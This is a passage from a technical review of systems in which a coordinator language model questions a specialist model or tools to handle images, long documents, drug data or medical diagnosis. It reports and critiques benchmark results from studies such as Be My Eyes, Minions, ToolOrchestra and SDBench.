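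The team used questions with known answers to train this filter to predict whether a statement had led the language model to the right answer. The filter also receives the image, so it can detect errors that a coordinator without the image could not.

The test questions required outside knowledge as well as the picture. The table shows the coordinator's accuracy when given a general caption and different types of additional evidence.

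| Additional evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| BLIP-2's answer to the original question | 45.17% |
| All the new questions and answers | 45.25% |
| One new question and answer, chosen at random | 41.31% |
| Statements that passed the filter | 47.63% |
| The best new question and answer, chosen with hindsight | 63.52% |

Asking more questions barely helped until the filter removed some of the answers. The last row suggests that much more useful information was available, but this is an overestimate because choosing the best result for each question also counts lucky guesses, which are more likely with several attempts.

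Adding the team's method to three existing systems raised accuracy on this test by an average of 2.15 points. The gain was 4.09 points for a system with general captions but only 0.92 for one whose captions already took the user's question into account. For the third system, the gain was 1.4 points in a single run and 0.2 when both versions combined five runs. Combining five runs of the third system without the new questions raised its accuracy by 3.2 points, more than twice the gain from adding the questions in a single run.

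*Instruction-tuned Self-Questioning Framework for Multimodal Reasoning* (Jang, Heo and colleagues, 2025) measured how much correct answers would help. Its questioner, answerer and reasoner were versions of the same image model, so the questioner also had the picture. The reasoner scored 85.1% without help and 89.5% when given one human-written question with its correct answer. Three such pairs raised the score to 91.2% and all available pairs raised it to 91.7%, so the first pair accounted for two-thirds of the total gain.

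When the system wrote and answered its own questions, it scored 86.8%, compared with 85.5% for the original model. On open-ended questions in a second test, self-questioning reduced accuracy from about 61% to 56%. The team attributes the fall partly to wrong answers and partly to scoring that rejected synonyms. In one case, the questioner sensibly asked whether a pancake was missing a piece, and the answerer wrongly said yes.

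### Training the specialist for conversation

ChatCaptioner and IdealGPT used existing image models without further training. In *Be My Eyes*, Huang and colleagues trained the specialist for its role. The specialist describes the image and the user's question, replies to the coordinator's requests for detail and gives the final answer.

The team had no suitable conversations for training, so they simulated them:

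1. They took computer-generated charts and diagrams and had GPT-4o write questions that required the picture.
2. GPT-4o answered each question with the image in front of it, and the team treated this answer as correct.
3. GPT-4o then played both the specialist and the coordinator. The team ran up to eight conversations per question and kept one that reached the correct answer.
4. They discarded questions that GPT-4o could answer without the image and questions for which no conversation succeeded.

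This left 12,145 conversations, and the specialist learned to produce its side of them. Most of the unsuccessful questions involved pictures too complex or abstract to describe well in words. The specialist therefore never practised on the cases where this design is weakest.

The main tests were MMMU, which has university-level questions with pictures; MMMU-Pro, a harder version of it; and two sets of mathematical problems. The specialist in these results was Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

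| System | MMMU | MMMU-Pro | MathVista | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist alone, before training | 54.0% | 39.8% | 65.1% | 27.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 without the image | 54.8% | 36.8% | 37.1% | 42.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with the specialist | 67.4% | 57.2% | 72.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-4o without the image | 48.9% | 29.4% | 30.9% | 28.8% |
| GPT-4o without the image, with the specialist | 64.6% | 49.9% | 68.3% | 32.8% |
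| GPT-4o with the image | 68.3% | 56.7% | 65.6% | 36.4% |

With DeepSeek-R1 as coordinator, the pair beat GPT-4o, which was given the image, on three of the four tests. The pair's largest lead was 12.1 points on MathVision, but DeepSeek-R1 led by 6.2 points on that test without any image. About half of the pair's lead therefore came from DeepSeek-R1's stronger reasoning and from questions it could answer from the text.

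The last two rows are a better test of the design because the coordinator is the same model in both. Replacing GPT-4o's own vision with the specialist's reports lowered its scores by 3.6 to 6.8 points on three tests and raised its score by 2.7 points on MathVista.

The team also compared answers to individual MMMU-Pro questions from the specialist alone, GPT-4o with the image, and the pair with GPT-4o as coordinator. On more than half of the questions, all three were right or all three were wrong. In the next largest group, the specialist alone was wrong and the pair was right. In the group after that, GPT-4o was right with the image but the pair was wrong, often because the specialist had misperceived something or described it badly.

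In one successful case, the specialist alone identified the plant in a botanical drawing as a grass. In conversation with GPT-4o, it reported long, narrow leaves and added that the plant was probably aquatic. GPT-4o reasoned that the leaves fitted both grasses and sedges but the habitat favoured a sedge, which was correct. The specialist had inferred this deciding clue from the drawing, and if the inference had been wrong, GPT-4o could not have detected the error.

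### A shared record instead of a conversation

*SeeingEye* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the conversation with a structured record of three fields that the models update. The specialist fills in a description of the image and a confidence rating of low, mid or high, and the coordinator writes a request for missing information.

The specialist is a model with 3 billion parameters that can use tools to read text in an image, crop the image, or divide it into a grid and describe the relevant part. In one example, the question was which animal appeared on a poster. The first description mentioned only a church building. The specialist then found the part of the grid that contained the poster and added to the description that it showed a person holding a dove. The coordinator, a text-only model with 8 billion parameters, could then answer. When its confidence is low, the coordinator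 can write a request and start another round, up to a limit of three.

The confidence rating records some of the uncertainty that an ordinary sentence can leave out, and the coordinator gets one current description instead of a growing log. But when the specialist revises a description, it may remove a contradiction that would have alerted the coordinator to an error. The record is also less structured than its name implies, because it holds everything about the image in one block of text.

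SeeingEye scored 60.8% on MMMU, compared with 48.3% for its specialist alone and 51.6% for a model from the same family with 32 billion parameters. It also led the larger model by 11.7 points on the standard version of MMMU-Pro, but trailed it by 5.5 points on MIA-Bench, a test of following detailed instructions about images. The main comparison has no score for the coordinator without the image, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the coordinator's knowledge and how much from the specialist's reports.

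SeeingEye's advantage on MMMU almost disappeared when the team gave the larger model three attempts and counted the best. The larger model then scored 60.67%, against 60.78% for SeeingEye, at nearly the same average cost of just over one cent per question. If the best attempt was chosen by checking the right answer, the comparison favours the larger model, since a real user couldn't do that. But allowing it only one attempt favours SeeingEye, which can go through three rounds.

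Zhang, Liu and colleagues also report a large benefit from repeated rounds. On the version of MMMU-Pro that puts the whole question inside an image, they report scores of 34.2% with one round, 36.8% with two and 44.6% with three. But their main results give the three-round system 33.3% on this version and 44.62% on the standard one, so the 44.6% may have come from the standard version. If so, three rounds did no better than one. The ten-point gain is therefore not reliable evidence that follow-up questions help.

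The experiments also don't isolate the benefit of the structured record. The team compared SeeingEye with OpenManus, a general agent program that could call an image model as a tool. SeeingEye scored much higher, but OpenManus scored only 18.2% on standard MMMU-Pro, below the 25.8% that SeeingEye's small specialist achieved alone. Because OpenManus used its image model so badly, SeeingEye's higher score is weak evidence for the value of the record. A better test would keep the same models and tools and replace the record with ordinary conversation.

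### Description, follow-up questions and training

The *Be My Eyes* experiments make it possible to roughly separate three sources of improvement. The table shows the gains in percentage points with GPT-4o as the coordinator.

| Source of the gain | MMMU | MMMU-Pro | MathVista | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One exchange, compared with no image | 15.1 | 18.9 | 36.3 | 2.2 |
| Further exchanges | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
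| Training the specialist | 1.9 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 2.2 |

The gains in the three rows can't be added together, because training also improves the first description. The second row includes the effect of changing which model gives the final answer. Even so, most of the benefit on three of the tests came from the first exchange.

Huang and colleagues conclude that training mainly taught the specialist to collaborate, since its solo scores hardly changed on most tests. On MathVista, however, its solo score rose by 2.6 points, which could account for most of the pair's gain. After training, the specialist scored 67.7% alone and 68.3% with GPT-4o as coordinator, so the coordinator contributed very little.

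Follow-up questions helped more in other systems. They added 6.6 points in IdealGPT, and in the four-version experiment by Zhang, Sun and colleagues, the full loop scored 5.7 points higher than a single question. Unlike the specialist in *Be My Eyes*, BLIP-2 writes IdealGPT's first caption without being given the user's question, so follow-up questions can add more information.

Several tests have measured how much a first description leaves out. *CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had a text-only model answer 33,027 multiple-choice questions about 657 images from captions alone. Scores were lower than when models answered from the images themselves, by 9.2% to 16.4% with captions from strong commercial models and by 11% to 32.4% with captions from open ones. Models that were about equally good at answering questions about images could differ greatly in how useful their captions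 were. A developer who picks a specialist by its scores on ordinary image questions may therefore pick one that describes images badly.

Captions lose information mostly by omitting it. In *CapProbe* (2026), the best captions, written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, let a reader model attempt 73.7% of the questions. It answered 68.7% of all the questions correctly, so about 93% of its attempts were right. The captions of all 13 models were weakest on counts, attributes and camera features. In *Cross-modal Identity Mapping* (2026), a model that read only captions of cat and dog pictures could nearly always tell the species, but was much worse at naming the breed.

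A follow-up question can recover a detail missing from an image description, such as an animal's breed or the number of objects, if the specialist can detect it. Spatial layout is harder to put into words. *MOSAIC* (2026), a test of assistants' long-term memory, compared images with text on questions about how things were arranged. Replacing the original image with a list of objects lowered the score by 43.3 points. Even an explicit description of the layout recovered only 15.4 of those points, leaving nearly two-thirds of the loss.

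### When the coordinator can see

The leading models now accept images, so a coordinator can often examine the picture itself. GPT-4o's results suggest that it usually should, because the model's own vision was better than the specialist's reports on three of four tests. The remaining argument for a separate specialist is that models with access to an image may still use it poorly.

*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) found severe failures on 17 kinds of task that require a viewer to look actively at a picture. GPT-5.5, the best of six leading models in July 2026, solved only 9 of 85 problems, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3. Three people averaged 96.1%. A text-only coordinator might not do better, since the image model it questions might fail in the same way.

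The questioning design is useful partly because each question starts a new turn. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) tested the effect of a new turn by replacing the image after a model had reasoned about it, then prompting the model to look again. Across four comparisons, accuracy ranged from 34% to 61% when the prompt was part of the model's continuing answer, and from 58% to 85% when the same request came as a new message from the user. The new image and the earlier reasoning were the same in both conditions. A single model could get this benefit if the surrounding program sent its questions back to it as new messages, so the result is not evidence for using two models.

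A written description can lead a model to wrong answers even when the model also has the image. *Query-Dependent Use of Generated Descriptions for Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2026) gave models a picture and a caption that the models had written themselves. The caption helped with questions about the whole scene but turned many correct answers about small details into wrong ones. Neutral text, a caption for another image and the same words in random order did not have this combination of effects, so the caption's content, not just its length, was the cause. A coordinator with vision may need to ignore a specialist's general description when the question concerns a detail.

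The specialist can also return part of the image. In *PixelEyes* (2026), one part of the system locates the evidence and passes a tight crop of the image to a reasoning model. With 8 billion parameters, the system scored 94.2% on V*, a test of finding small details, and beat a model with 235 billion parameters on V* and two tests with high-resolution images. Finding the right place is not enough by itself, since Mini-o3, an earlier system, located the target in 78.5% of cases on a related test but answered only 44.3% of the questions correctly. The PixelEyes result supports separating perception from reasoning, but its reasoning model receives pixels and doesn't depend on a written report.

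Some researchers have separated seeing from reasoning within one model. *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (2026) trains a model to alternate between recording what it sees, in marked passages, and reasoning about it, with the image available throughout. In *ViThinker*, You, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that converting an image to text too early discards geometry and layout. Their model learns to issue internal queries that produce visual features instead of sentences, and it improved on several visual tests without calling another model.

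A separate specialist is still necessary when the coordinator accepts only text, as many small models do. Even then, the specialist doesn't have to communicate in sentences. *Latent-Lens* (2026) passes a vision model's internal representations to a small text-only model and compares this with sending text. But in its question-answering tests, the instructions limit the vision model's text to a single word or short phrase, and the text-only model can't ask for more. The results don't show how internal representations would compare with a full questioning loop.

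A specialist might also be worth consulting for its expertise. On the medical questions in MMMU, Huang and colleagues found that Lingshu-7B, the medical image model, scored 65.3% alone and DeepSeek-R1 scored 56.0% without the images. Together they scored 76.7%, although Lingshu-7B's training for conversation had included no medical examples. GPT-4o, a general model that can process images itself, scored 78.0%. A specialist is useful to a coordinator that can process images only if it knows or detects something the coordinator would miss, which a model labeled as medical may not.

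## Experiments with document readers and scientific models

A text-only coordinator has to ask an image model about pictures. It could read a long document itself, but the user pays for every token it reads. In *Minions*, Narayan, Biderman and colleagues (2025) gave the document to a small model on the user's computer and had a large commercial model in the cloud ask about it. The coordinator was GPT-4o, and in the main results the specialist was Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Both models date from 2024.

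The questions came from three tests: FinanceBench (calculations from companies' financial reports), LongHealth (patients' medical records) and QASPER (scientific papers). The team made LongHealth and QASPER harder by adding the records of ten other patients or the text of ten other papers. The average input ranged from 54,000 tokens for the papers to 143,000 for the financial reports.

### Free conversation and split jobs

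The simpler design, Minion, is a questioning loop. In the team's example, the user asks for the 2015 depreciation and amortisation margin of AMD, a chip company. The answer is the depreciation and amortisation figure divided by revenue. Both models receive the question, but only the local model receives the report. The cloud model might begin by asking for both figures, and the local model, which has the whole report in its input, replies. The cloud model then answers the user or asks for more, up to a limit on the number of rounds.

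In the second design, MinionS, the cloud model writes a program instead of a message. One round has four steps:

1. The cloud model, which has the question but not the report, writes a short Python function. The function cuts the report into passages of a few pages and pairs each passage with simple instructions, such as to extract total revenue for 2015. Each pairing is a job, so fewer than fifteen lines of code can create hundreds of jobs.
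2. The user's computer runs the function, and the local model does the jobs in parallel. Each reply contains an explanation, a citation copied from the passage, and an answer. If the passage lacks the information, the local model must abstain by writing "None" in all three fields.
3. The program discards the abstentions and sends the other replies to the cloud model.
4. The cloud model decides whether it has enough evidence. If replies conflict, its instructions tell it to rely on the one with the best explanation and citation. It then does the division and answers, or starts another round, perhaps with jobs that look more closely at one passage.

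The local model must be able to abstain because most jobs concern a passage that doesn't contain the answer. Suppose a report has 40 passages and only one gives the 2015 revenue. If the local model wrongly finds an answer in 5% of the others, the cloud model receives about two wrong figures along with the right one. A citation can help it choose, for example by showing that a figure belongs to 2014. But the cloud model can't check whether a quotation is real without the report. A program on the user's computer could, by searching the passage for the exact words.

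The local model used the three-field reply for financial reports. For medical records and papers, it returned direct quotations under headings and left out anything it couldn't find. Both formats send exact extracts to the cloud, which would be a problem for a hospital that split the work to keep its files private. Narayan and colleagues studied cost and accuracy but did not study privacy.

### What the savings cost in accuracy

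The table shows the results with the 8-billion-parameter local model. Costs are the average fees for the cloud model per question.

| System | Average accuracy | Cost | Financial reports | Medical records | Scientific papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud model alone | 72.4% | $0.233 | 82.6% | 74.8% | 59.8% |
| Local model alone | 44.4% | $0 | 32.6% | 46.8% | 53.8% |
| Free conversation (Minion) | 63.0% | $0.008 | 80.4% | 63.5% | 45.0% |
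| Split jobs (MinionS) | 70.9% | $0.042 | 80.4% | 74.0% | 58.2% |

Free conversation between the local and cloud models kept 87% of the cloud model's accuracy at about a thirtieth of the price. Narayan and colleagues mistakenly say at one point that it closed 87% of the gap between the two models. The local model scored 44.4% by itself, so conversation recovered 18.6 of the 28 points between them, or about two-thirds. Splitting the work into jobs recovered about 95% of the gap at 18% of the cloud model's price.

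On scientific papers, free conversation scored 8.8 points lower than the local model alone. The local model had the same papers and user question in both cases, so the loss must come from the cloud model's questions or its use of the replies. On financial reports, conversation did as well as splitting the work into jobs. That test had only 64 questions, and the cloud model alone answered just one or two more correctly than either design.

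These costs exclude the expense of running the user's own computer. They also exclude waiting time, which the team estimated but didn't measure. In their worked example, one round of split jobs takes at most 4.75 times as long as having a large cloud model read the whole document, and each further round can add up to that much time again.

### One question at a time

In the free conversations, the team found that the cloud model often gave the local model complicated instructions about long texts. They tested each difficulty separately on Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller local model, with simple questions about passages from financial reports.

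Accuracy was 70.3% on instructions with one part, 39.8% with two, 19.5% with three and 14.8% with four. Some of this drop may come from the scoring. If a reply counted as correct only when every part was right, four independent answers at 70.3% accuracy would all be right 24% of the time. The measured 14.8% is well below that, so combining the parts probably made each of them harder.

Text length mattered less. Accuracy fell from 59.4% with a single passage of 512 tokens to 46.1% when the model had to find the answer among 128 such passages.

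A coordinator should therefore ask for one fact at a time, say where it is likely to be, and do any calculation itself. The MinionS prompt for financial reports forbids jobs that require calculations or complicated reasoning. The AMD question becomes two requests for figures, and the cloud model does the division. But with such narrow questions, a local model told to extract only the 2015 revenue may not mention a footnote that corrects it.

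The wording of questions matters most when the specialist is weak. With Qwen2.5-3B as the local model, free conversation scored 21.7% on financial reports and split jobs scored 78.3%. On medical records the scores were 28.1% and 64.5%. The cloud model was the same throughout, so a developer who had tried only free conversation would have concluded the small model was useless. However, split jobs with a 1-billion-parameter model recovered only about half of the cloud model's accuracy. Even with larger models, the method depends on recent progress. The best pair available in November 2023 scored 34.0% on medical records and 17.8% on papers, compared with 74.0% and 58.2% for the pair in the table.

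Increasing the number of different instructions per round from one to 16 raised accuracy by up to 14 points and doubled the amount of text the cloud model had to read, but going beyond 16 reduced accuracy. Cutting documents into passages of 5 pages instead of 100 added 11.7 points for 2.4 times as much text. Repeating the same job was less efficient, adding 7.4 points on average for five times as much text, and accuracy began to fall after 16 repeats. This is roughly what one would expect if a model tends to make the same mistake each time.

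Follow-up questions also helped in free conversation. With the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, allowing five rounds instead of one raised accuracy by 8.5 points. This was a much larger gain than Huang and colleagues found with images, probably because a first reply about a 100,000-token document leaves out more than a first description of a picture.

A coordinator can also obtain passages without a second language model. In *retrieval*, a search program picks the passages that best match the question, and the coordinator reads them. On financial reports, GPT-4o scored higher with at least 50 short passages from a conventional keyword search than with the full report. But no version of retrieval matched the accuracy of free conversation at the same low price.

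Retrieval did worse at summarising novels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the summaries out of 5, giving an average of 3.01 to those from MinionS, 3.06 to those from GPT-4o alone, and at most 2.48 to those based on retrieval. A summary needs information from the whole book, which suits a specialist that reads every passage. But the comparison put retrieval at a disadvantage, because the search program had to find the passages that best matched the phrase "Summarize the provided text".

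### A specialist in drug discovery

In drug discovery, a specialist may be useful because it has knowledge that the coordinator lacks, whereas the local model in MinionS knows less than its coordinator and is useful because it has the document. In *TxGemma*, Wang, Schmidgall and colleagues (2025) trained Google's open Gemma-2 models on about seven million examples from 66 tasks, such as predicting whether a molecule is toxic or can pass from the blood into the brain. The models take molecules as SMILES strings, which describe a chemical structure in a line of text. The largest model came close to or beat the best specialised program on 50 tasks, and beat it on 26 of those.

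TxGemma-Predict answers questions with a letter or a number and is poor at conversation. In one exchange, the team asked it which properties help a drug to enter the brain, and it listed several. When they then asked whether a particular drug had those properties and told it not to answer with a letter, it replied "(B)". TxGemma-Chat, which the team trained on a mixture of drug data and general conversation, can discuss its predictions, but it typically scored about 11% lower on the prediction tasks.

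The team made both versions available to Gemini, which coordinates a system named Agentic-Tx. Five of Agentic-Tx's 18 tools use TxGemma-Predict to predict toxicity in patients, toxicity in laboratory tests, whether a drug causes mutations, how strongly it inhibits a protein, and whether it would pass an early clinical trial. Gemini chooses the tool and supplies the molecule, with a protein or disease if needed, and the tool puts these into the format that TxGemma-Predict requires. A sixth tool passes free-form questions to TxGemma-Chat. The other twelve search the web and scientific literature or look up molecules, genes and proteins.

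In a published example, the user gives two candidate molecules, A and B, and asks which is better for further development. The coordinator looks up both in a chemical database and finds that B is less soluble in fat, which it treats as an advantage. It then queries the toxicity tool only about B, and the tool reports without qualification that B is not toxic. The coordinator recommends B partly for this reason. If the tool had also predicted that A was safe, the toxicity result would have given no reason to prefer B, so the comparison is incomplete even if every answer in the transcript is correct.

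The next table compares three versions of Gemini with and without the 18 tools. Two of the tests were ChemBench-Mini, a set of general chemistry questions, and a ChemBench test of choosing between drug candidates. The other two were the chemistry questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and multiple-choice chemistry and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions by experts.

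| Coordinator | ChemBench-Mini (236 questions) | Drug candidates (1,001) | GPQA chemistry (47) | Humanity's Last Exam (235) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74.9% → 80.6% | 55.6% → 65.0% | 48.2% → 51.8% | 10.6% → 11.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 79.6% → 83.4% | 58.4% → 65.5% | 53.3% → 62.4% | 11.1% → 14.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.8% → 84.5% | 65.5% → 66.2% | 79.5% → 81.7% | 17.9% → 20.1% |

The tools helped in every case. On the two ChemBench tests, the gain shrank as the coordinator improved. On the one about choosing between drug candidates, it fell from 9.4 points to 7.1 and then to 0.7. Gemini 2.5 Pro without tools matched Gemini 2.0 Pro with all 18 on that test. The gain did not shrink steadily on the other two tests, where Gemini 2.0 Pro gained the most. Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain of 2.2 points on GPQA amounts to one question.

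It's also unclear how much of the gain came from TxGemma. Wang and colleagues compare Gemini with no tools to Gemini with all of them, but report no version that lacks only the six TxGemma tools. On Humanity's Last Exam, the coordinator mostly searched Wikipedia and PubMed, a database of medical research. It often used the toxicity tools to choose between drug candidates, and frequent use coincided with higher accuracy, but it also used the chemical database heavily on the same questions. To isolate TxGemma's contribution, the team could run the same six tools on the original Gemma-2 and measure how far the scores fell.

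### Databases in place of specialists

Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TxAgent*, ran a test of this kind on a system that gets most of its facts from databases. The system, also called TxAgent, is an 8-billion-parameter model trained to choose among 211 tools, most of which look up facts in sources such as the drug labels approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It consults the tools through function calls rather than ordinary sentences.

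In one case, a boy with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, needs a drug that is neither a steroid nor from a class that works only for certain mutations. TxAgent calls a function that lists drugs for the disease, gets ten, and selects Duvyzat. It then tries to check whether children can take the drug, but the function it calls returns nothing relevant. It finds another function, get_pediatric_use_by_drug_name, which confirms that Duvyzat is suitable for children over six. The failed call was easy to notice, but a plausible guess by a language model might have been missed.

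To measure the value of the databases, the team replaced the real tools with language models that imitated each tool's output from a description of it. Accuracy on DrugPC, a test of 3,168 multiple-choice questions about drugs, fell from 93.8% to 72.7% with GPT-4o as the imitator and to 68.7% with Llama-3.1-8B. The coordinator and the questions were the same, so the difference came from the quality of the tools' answers.

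The test favours databases, because the team wrote the questions from FDA documents about drugs approved in 2024, which the language models were unlikely to have learned about. GPT-4o scored 76.4% when it answered the questions directly, 3.7 points more than TxAgent scored when it called GPT-4o as a function. When the specialist is a general model that could do the whole task, a weaker coordinator can make the result worse.

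### Learning whom to ask

TxAgent learned to choose tools by imitating about 85,000 worked examples. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) instead used reinforcement learning to train a coordinator, Orchestrator-8B. As in Hartmann and colleagues' training, the model made several attempts at each task and learned from those with higher rewards. It can call search engines, a program that runs code, and other language models, some much stronger than itself.

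The training combines three rewards:

- The outcome reward is 1 if the attempt solves the task and 0 if it fails.
- The efficiency reward is higher for attempts that cost less money and take less time.
- The preference reward is higher for attempts that use the tools a user prefers. For example, someone with confidential files might want to avoid sending anything to outside companies.

For each attempt, the program makes a list M of how many times the model called each tool, followed by the outcome, cost and time. It rescales each entry to between 0 and 1 by comparing it with the other attempts, so that the cheapest gets 1 for cost. A second list, P, contains the weight the user gives to each entry. The total reward is

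R = M · P if the attempt solves the task, and R = 0 otherwise

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A cheap failure therefore earns nothing. One weakness is that M counts calls, so a successful attempt can earn more by calling a favoured tool again even if the extra call was useless.

The team varied the available tools and their prices during training so that the model would not learn one fixed routine. They then tested it on Humanity's Last Exam; on FRAMES, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles; and on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service. The table shows the average cost and time per question over the first two tests. "Basic tools" are search, code and functions such as flight lookup.

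| Coordinator and tools | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, basic tools | 4.7% | 26.5% | 40.7% | 1.3¢ | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, basic tools and models | 30.6% | 68.9% | 72.3% | 27.6¢ | 18.3 |
| Orchestrator-8B, basic tools and models | 37.1% | 76.3% | 80.2% | 9.2¢ | 8.2 |
| GPT-5, basic tools | 35.1% | 74.0% | 77.7% | 30.2¢ | 19.8 |
| GPT-5, basic tools and models | 21.2% | 57.5% | 62.3% | 17.8¢ | 13.6 |

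Orchestrator-8B beat GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, at less than a third of the cost, though GPT-5 was one of the models it could call. Orchestrator-8B is a trained version of Qwen3-8B, so comparing the first three rows separates the effect of access to other models from the effect of training. On Humanity's Last Exam, access raised the score by 25.9 points and training raised it by another 6.5. Training had a larger effect on cost, which fell by two-thirds.

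The saving came from calling expensive models less often. Without training, Qwen3-8B called GPT-5 an average of six times per task. Orchestrator-8B called it 1.6 times and made about as many calls to GPT-5-mini, a cheaper model, and to a local search program.

A strong model can be poor at choosing which other models to consult. GPT-5's score on Humanity's Last Exam fell by 13.9 points when it could call other models as well as the basic tools. Su and colleagues attribute the fall to GPT-5's frequent delegation to the weaker GPT-5-mini, which it called 5.6 times per task. In an earlier trial with four models to choose from, 98% of its calls went to GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini, although its instructions were to get the best results at the lowest cost.

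Orchestrator-8B could also coordinate models that it had not been trained with. With a new set that excluded GPT-5, it scored 22.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, 73.8% on FRAMES and 48.8% on τ²-Bench, ahead of every other coordinator using the same set. Two of these scores were far below its earlier ones, but the other coordinators' scores also fell, so the new models may have been less useful.

The training mainly teaches the coordinator which tools to call and when. The rewards depend on which tools it calls, what the calls cost and whether the task succeeds, so better wording raises the reward only if it leads to a correct or cheaper result. Hartmann and colleagues, in contrast, rewarded each question for its expected information gain. ToolOrchestra's training tools also include separate models that write search queries, so the coordinator does less of the wording itself. Orchestrator-8B may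 still have learned to write better requests, since it has to write something in each call. An experiment could test this by keeping its choice of models and having the untrained Qwen3-8B write the messages.

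## Tests in which the facts must be asked for

Medical tests for language models usually supply a paragraph with the patient's complaint, history, examination and test results, followed by a list of diagnoses to choose from. These tests can't measure how well a model asks questions, because whoever wrote the paragraph has already decided which facts matter. A similar version of the York problem would state that the clock showed ten to two and that the train left at 14:05. The model would only have to subtract, so it could get full marks even if it would never have asked about the clock.

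Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, argue that these tests can hide serious faults, such as settling on a diagnosis too early or ordering tests indiscriminately. Using harder cases doesn't solve the problem. Earlier researchers used difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, but they gave the model a summary of the whole case and asked for its ten most likely diagnoses.

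In MediQ, the 2024 test with a simulated patient, the model chooses whether to ask another question or answer. Hartmann and colleagues treat asking an informative question and recognising when there is enough information as separate skills. They cite research by Laban and colleagues in which models often failed to recognise that they needed more information. Hartmann and colleagues rewarded both skills when training on 20 Questions, and they report that this also improved the smaller of their two models on MediQ, though by less than one percentage point.

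MediQ is a limited test of either skill. Nori and colleagues point out that its cases come from exam-style questions a few sentences long. The model can question the patient but can't order tests. The answers are multiple choice, so the model can use the options to decide what to ask about, and it may still guess right if it learns nothing useful.

### The Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark

Nori and colleagues at Microsoft built a harder test, the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench), from 304 consecutive cases that the New England Journal of Medicine published between 2017 and 2025. The journal selects these cases for their difficulty and teaching value. Each runs to several pages, but SDBench starts each one with only two or three sentences. One case begins with a 29-year-old woman who has a sore throat, with swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, and has not improved on antimicrobial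 drugs.

The coordinator can be a person or an AI system, and the case file is the hidden input. On each turn, the coordinator can ask about the patient's history or examination, order tests, or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the gatekeeper takes the specialist's place. It is o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, and has the complete file, including the diagnosis. It follows rules that physicians devised and reveals only what a clinician could learn from that question or test. It gives no hints or interpretations, and it refuses vague requests, so a coordinator must order a complete blood count instead of "blood work".

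Another model, the judge, scores the coordinator's diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale that physicians wrote. The judge is o3, a larger OpenAI reasoning model. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, which means the disease is right and any missing detail would leave the treatment largely unchanged.

The program also tracks the total cost. Consecutive questions count as one $300 visit, which ends when the coordinator orders a test. A language model translates each test into standard US billing codes, which the program looks up in a large health system's 2023 price list. Without this cost, a coordinator could raise its score by ordering every scan available. The cost is also a rough proxy for the discomfort, risk and delay that tests impose on patients.

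### One model in five roles

The team's own coordinator is the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO. In this system, a single language model writes a discussion among five imaginary doctors:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diseases and updates their probabilities after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that best distinguish between those diseases.
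- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could refute it.
- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests where they would reveal the same thing, and vetoes expensive tests that would reveal little.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the names of the tests are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

None of the five roles has information that the others lack, and all of them can share the same model's errors. The roles divide the work of choosing the next question. BED-LLM chose its questions by calculating expected information gain, while MAI-DxO relies on the model's judgement of which test would be most useful.

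After the discussion, the panel agrees to ask questions, order tests or give a diagnosis. It can give a diagnosis only if its certainty exceeds a threshold. In a transcript the team published, the program then sends a standard message asking whether the panel is quite sure and whether another question or test could rule the diagnosis out. The case ends when the panel repeats its diagnosis. Since the same model estimates the certainty and answers the challenge, an overconfident model could pass both checks.

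In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Working alone, o3 suspected that antibiotics had poisoned the patient. It ordered a brain scan and a recording of brain activity, which brought the total cost to $3,431, and reached the wrong diagnosis. In the panel's first round, Dr. Hypothesis raised the possibility that the patient had been exposed to a poison in the hospital, so the panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests. The patient admitted drinking it, and a blood test supported this. The total cost was $795.

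### Accuracy and cost

The AI systems in the table attempted all 304 cases. The physicians attempted only the 56 most recent, on which the AI systems tended to do slightly better than on the full set. All versions of MAI-DxO used o3.

| Coordinator | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
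| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The version with a budget cost 69% less than o3 alone and solved about four more cases. Another version ran several panels independently and had a further panel choose among their diagnoses. It solved about 21 more cases than o3 alone but cost only 8% less. A single panel without a budget cost 40% less than o3 alone, and its 3.3-point gain in accuracy could have been due to chance.

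Neither comparison is entirely fair to o3. The combined panels had several attempts at each case, while o3 had one. When o3 worked alone, its prompt told it to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis, but didn't mention cost. Some of the saving may therefore come from telling MAI-DxO that tests cost money, and one extra sentence in o3's prompt could have told o3 the same thing. The team also didn't remove the five roles one at a time, so it's unclear which ones matter.

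MAI-DxO raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across models from several companies, and weak models gained the most. Nori and colleagues call the low spending of weak models a false economy, because these models considered too few diseases and so never ordered the tests that would have confirmed or excluded the others.

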